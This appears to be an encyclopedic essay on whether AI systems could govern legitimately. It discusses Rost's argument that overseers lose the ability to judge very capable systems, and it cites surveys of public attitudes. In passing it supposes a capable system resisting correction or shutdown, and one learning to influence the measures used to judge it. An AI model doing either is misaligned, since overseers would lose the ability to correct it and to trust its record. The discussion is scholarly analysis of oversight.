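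The same arrangement can satisfy one account and fail another. Suppose the traffic system has an excellent record, but nobody can explain its choices and the city's contract makes it impossible to switch off for ten years. Raz's account could support its authority, while Rawls's and Pettit's would count against it.

### Knowing best and being in charge

David Estlund argues that the ability to make better decisions doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. Supporters of government by AI often start from the claim that it would make better decisions, and Estlund calls the step from such a claim to a right to rule the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know that you should stop smoking, but that doesn't give the doctor the right to lock up your cigarettes. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but he argues that reasonable people can disagree about who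 those people are, so nobody may impose their own choice of expert on everyone else.

Tests can settle some of that disagreement for an AI system. A city can test whether the system predicts passenger numbers better than the city's planners do, but it cannot test who best weighs twelve cleaners' jobs against thousands of other people's trips, because that test would need an agreed right answer.

Estlund's argument doesn't depend on the expert being ignorant or outnumbered, so it matters more as AI improves and may weaken some older arguments for democracy. Robert Dahl argued against rule by wise guardians partly because no group of people had ever shown the necessary knowledge. Rost points out that a superintelligent system might have it. Hélène Landemore argues that large, varied groups can outperform individual experts, but it is unclear whether that would hold against a mind very unlike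 a human one.

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher applied similar reasoning to what he called the "threat of algocracy", or rule by algorithm. He argued that legitimate public decisions require procedures that people can take part in and understand. Governments increasingly rely on algorithms that limit both participation and understanding, so they risk losing legitimacy even if their decisions improve. As the algorithms get better, it becomes harder to argue for doing without them. Danaher doubted that either resisting the trend or finding ways for people to keep up with it would fully work.

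Danaher's requirement that people understand the procedure needs some qualification. Few citizens understand their country's tax law, but that doesn't make every tax illegitimate. They can turn to accountants, journalists and opposition politicians who understand it and have reason to speak up if something is wrong. Danaher's worry is therefore most serious where no human understands the decision.

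### Rost's argument

Rost examines that situation by imagining an AI system that is far more capable than any human institution across much of government. A constitution confines it to one field, such as checking that states comply with treaties, and other institutions keep all their remaining powers. People can suspend or dissolve the system, and they have to renew its authority regularly. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. Rost concludes that even under such a careful mandate, the system would fail several basic requirements of good government.

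The argument starts from the premise that theories of government assume rulers and ruled with roughly comparable minds. Citizens must be able to follow a justification on Rawls's account, judge a record on Raz's, and tell when an interference is arbitrary on Pettit's. Philosophers rarely stated this assumption because every government they knew consisted of people. Not every citizen has to understand everything, though. Rost gives the example of a judge's 200-page opinion, which hardly anyone will read but a diligent reader could follow.

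Rost infers from this that overseers must be able to judge an agent independently, as legislators can judge a central bank by its inflation target. The next premise, that overseers lose this ability under radical asymmetry, is true by definition, because Rost calls a gap radical only once they have lost it. Whether a particular system has passed that point remains open and can depend on the task, since the same system might have passed it for pension reform but still be far from it for boiler repairs.

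Finally, Rost argues that checks which used to be independent weaken together when nobody can follow an AI system's reasoning. Accountability requires overseers to see what an agent does, make it justify itself and impose consequences. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still have to answer to a parliament that can replace its leaders. But publishing an AI system's reasoning achieves little if nobody can follow it, and overseers can't evaluate the system's answers or tell when it deserves a penalty. Public justification and the ability to contest decisions depend on the same understanding, so they fail too, much as AI checkers with a shared blind spot miss the same mistakes.

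This last step is persuasive for checks that depend on judgement, but some checks don't. In a companion paper, Rost notes that a regulator can order a system to shut down without understanding how it works. Similarly, a one-year mandate expires even if no one understands what the system did with it. Such checks are blunt, because overseers who can't judge a system are as likely to stop a good one as a bad one. But the checks still give people some power over the system.

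### Which failures people could repair

Rost sorts the failures by what it would take to repair them.

| What might repair the failure | What fails | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Technical progress | Accountability, and the system's willingness to accept correction and shutdown | Tools that show how a model reached a decision |
| Better institutions | Limits on the mandate, and the ability to cope if the system breaks down | An independent body to enforce the limits, and several systems instead of one |
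| New theory | Public justification, and freedom from domination | An account of how to justify a decision to people who cannot follow the reasoning |

Accepting shutdown is the hardest item to place. A system capable enough to resist might accept correction because it values doing so, but AI safety researchers have yet to work out how to train a system to have the right values. Engineers might instead build a system that could not resist however clever it was, but nobody has shown how to do this for one so capable. Rost's case also assumes that the system is not simply too weak to resist. Rost leaves open the possibility that a very capable system would decide for itself that accepting correction was wise. That would be welcome, but people could hardly rely on it in advance.

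Public justification belongs in the bottom row only if the reasoning is incomprehensible. Rost accepts that it would move to the top row if the reasoning turned out to be merely opaque, because better tools could then reveal that reasoning.

In the companion paper, Rost rated six arrangements, from sentencing tools in American courts to the voluntary safety commitments of AI companies, on the same requirements. Public justification and freedom from domination were under strain most consistently, which fits the theory. But both were already under strain with COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, even though it does no better than untrained volunteers. A government can evidently lose legitimacy through ordinary commercial secrecy, without any gap in capability.

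The American regulator of medical devices, by contrast, was under strain on only one of the six requirements, although it has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI. The companies' voluntary commitments did worst, failing four requirements and coming under strain on the other two. This could be because they cover the most capable systems or because they are the weakest institutions in the sample, and Rost acknowledges that six cases are not enough to tell which. Rost also made all the ratings alone. The comparison therefore gives some reason to think that good institutions help, but little evidence about what a radical gap would do.

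### Is the result built in?

Rost takes the requirements from democratic and republican theory, which already value reasons that citizens can understand. An AI system defined as beyond human understanding might therefore seem certain to fail them. Rost replies that the requirements are not rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, though it shows that the framework does not condemn everything. If legitimate power requires reasons that people can follow, and nobody can follow this system's reasons, no further evidence could change the verdict. Rost has a better reply, which is to accept that the framework has commitments and ask, for each failure, whether the AI system or the theory is at fault. Anyone who thinks such a system could govern legitimately then knows which commitment they have to give up or weaken.

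A council might justify its use of an AI system to residents without justifying each step of the system's reasoning, by pointing to published tests and a good record. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, and they could still tell patients that it relieved pain. But patients could tell whether their headache had gone, so the comparison works only where people can recognise a good result.

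### Could AI systems limit one another?

Rost's case has a single AI system at the top. Constitutions often protect people by dividing power, and Rost accepts that several systems with different goals might check one another. This would help if one of them broke down, and it might reduce domination.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a broader division of power in which certain advanced AI systems would be treated as a fourth centre of power in society, alongside the people, the state and business, and each of the four would limit the others. They claim that such systems already shape what people know and which choices they have, but not that the systems are persons.

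Dividing power makes abuse harder, but it does not by itself give people control. If two landlords must both agree before either can evict a tenant, the tenant is safer than with one landlord but still controls neither. On Pettit's account, citizens themselves must be able to contest what the systems do. Having several AI systems would help if residents could appoint one to argue for them and dismiss it if it argued badly. If the systems settled everything among themselves in terms no resident could follow, residents would still be subject to power they could not contest, even though several systems shared it.

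### Judging by results

Another response is to confine the AI system to fields where people can judge the outcome. Rost suggests any workable proposal might have to do this. Raz's account could then support the system's authority, because people would know whether following it served them well.

Suppose a city lets an AI system direct its ambulances every other week for a year. Ambulances arrive in 11 minutes on average in the weeks without the system and 9 minutes in the weeks with it. People can see this improvement without understanding why the system sent a particular ambulance down a particular street. They still have to choose what to measure, since the average could fall while the outlying villages wait longer, but they can notice that and ask for separate figures.

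Rost raises two problems with judging a very capable system by its record. It may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and it may learn to influence the measures people use to judge it. These problems aren't serious for the ambulances, as long as the alternate weeks provide a fair comparison and the hospital records the arrival times, but they are serious for pensions or foreign policy, where there is no second country to compare with and results take decades. Confinement is therefore a good answer for narrow tasks, but it would probably rule out many of the tasks where people most want superhuman help.

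Some philosophers go further and hold that a government is legitimate to the extent that it produces just outcomes. Rost calls this the strongest case for AI government, but argues that it leads to a regress. Someone independent has to evaluate the outcomes, which requires good measures. If only the AI system can tell whether those measures capture what people value, nobody independent of it can evaluate the outcomes.

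A defender of this view could reply that a government might be legitimate even if nobody could prove it, just as a bridge can be safe before an engineer inspects it. That is a fair point about what legitimacy is, but it is little practical help to a council deciding whether to renew a mandate, because the council needs a way to tell a good system from a bad one. People also disagree about which outcomes are just, as the cleaners and the other passengers might about the new bus network.

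### How much weight people would give to AI

Surveys suggest that most people would give AI a minor part in public decisions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a paper from 2026, cites a study in which more than 60% of participants would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight in a decision and politicians 75%. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* reports three British studies in which people also preferred AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or experts, and to advise them rather than decide by itself.

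Such approval may not carry over to a real election. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) also describes Tama, a suburb of Tokyo with about 150,000 people, where a candidate stood as an "AI mayor". Support for the "AI mayor" fell in later elections, to only 516 votes in 2022.

In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked people in Britain and Japan how much they supported AI in parliament. Average support was below the midpoint in every case, on a scale from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely).

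| Use of AI | Britain (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Helping members of parliament make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots deciding instead of politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Nearly four in five people in Britain gave the lowest possible score to having AI make decisions instead of politicians. British graduates were more favourable than non-graduates to AI that helps members of parliament but less favourable to AI that replaces them, so education does not simply increase support for AI. A later study, *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026), found that people in both countries it studied were fairly open to AI for routine administration but less so for complex or discretionary decisions.

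Americans make a similar distinction. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 70% said AI should help detect financial crime, but 60% opposed giving it any role in decisions about how to govern the country, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025).

The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public could help govern AI, surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries. Only 3.7% most wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, while 49.7% most wanted one that helped them understand the issues and left the decision to them. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never set the rules everyone lives under. Many of them seem to share Estlund's view that being right does not put you in charge. In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. The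 participants were mostly young and all online, so these figures do not represent the world's population.

Delegating to another person was the first choice of only 8.4% of respondents in that survey, so part of the resistance to AI may be a wish to have more say in general.

Expectations of government AI are also modest. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey across OECD member countries, most of them rich democracies, in which 35% of people were not confident of any of the six good outcomes listed. More people expected better-tailored services (43%) than fair treatment (35%), and only 37% expected humans to keep the final say in critical areas.

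### What changes people's minds

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people react when they learn more about government use of AI. Their 1,198 British participants read descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. In some descriptions people did the work, and in others AI did part of it, with clear benefits. A third group of descriptions included both those benefits and a risk: that the state would come to depend on the AI, that nobody could effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

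When the description mentioned only the benefits of AI, trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but people also felt less in control. When it also mentioned a risk, trust fell below its level for human officials. The share who felt a loss of control was 45.4% when humans did the work and 81.6% when the description mentioned dependence on AI. Wuttke and colleagues expect a "failure by success", in which early gains win support for AI and its wider use then makes people aware of the risks.

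The experiment only partly supports that forecast, because it compared AI at its most worrying with officials described neutrally. None of its descriptions mentioned the faults of human offices, such as lost files and long queues. Thinking about AI can also count against human decision-makers. Citizens who had been thinking about AI decisions judged human ones more harshly, according to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*.

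Much also depends on the alternative. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 Germans about two ways to choose sites for wind turbines, with officials making the final decision in both. People felt they had slightly less influence when an AI proposed the sites than when a citizens' council did, but they rated the fairness of the process and its results about the same. The survey dates from the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), which compares two waves of a survey, found that people had since become less willing to accept decisions by AI.

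### Why acceptance is not legitimacy

People can come to see a decision as more legitimate even though the decision and the power behind it stay the same. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an experiment with 181 people that used an AI interviewer to collect personal experiences of policy issues and an interactive display to show those experiences beside predicted support for each policy. People who used the display saw the process as more legitimate, although every participant faced decisions that went against their preferences. If the display helped them understand their neighbours' reasons, that is a real gain that Rawls would recognise. But a council could use the same display to win acceptance for a decision it had already made, much as a token human review made algorithmic judges seem fairer.

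People can also accept power that is not rightful, because they know too little about it or see no alternative. They can also reject rightful power, as when a court protects the rights of a defendant whom almost everyone hates. And a majority may be content with an arrangement that burdens other people. If 95% of residents approve of the new bus network, the council can infer very little from that about what it owes the cleaners.

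For Rawls, legitimacy depends on what reasonable citizens could endorse, for Raz on whether an authority in fact serves people well, and for Pettit on whether people can control it. Opinion polls don't settle legitimacy on any of these accounts, but they are useful evidence. If most people object to an AI system, the council may have failed to give them a reason they can accept, and the system will work badly if it depends on their cooperation and doesn't get it.

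A council could learn more by telling residents how often its system makes mistakes, who can overrule it and how they could have it switched off, and then asking whether they want it. Their answers would be closer to the considered endorsement Rawls had in mind. To satisfy Pettit, the council would also have to make sure residents really could have the system switched off.
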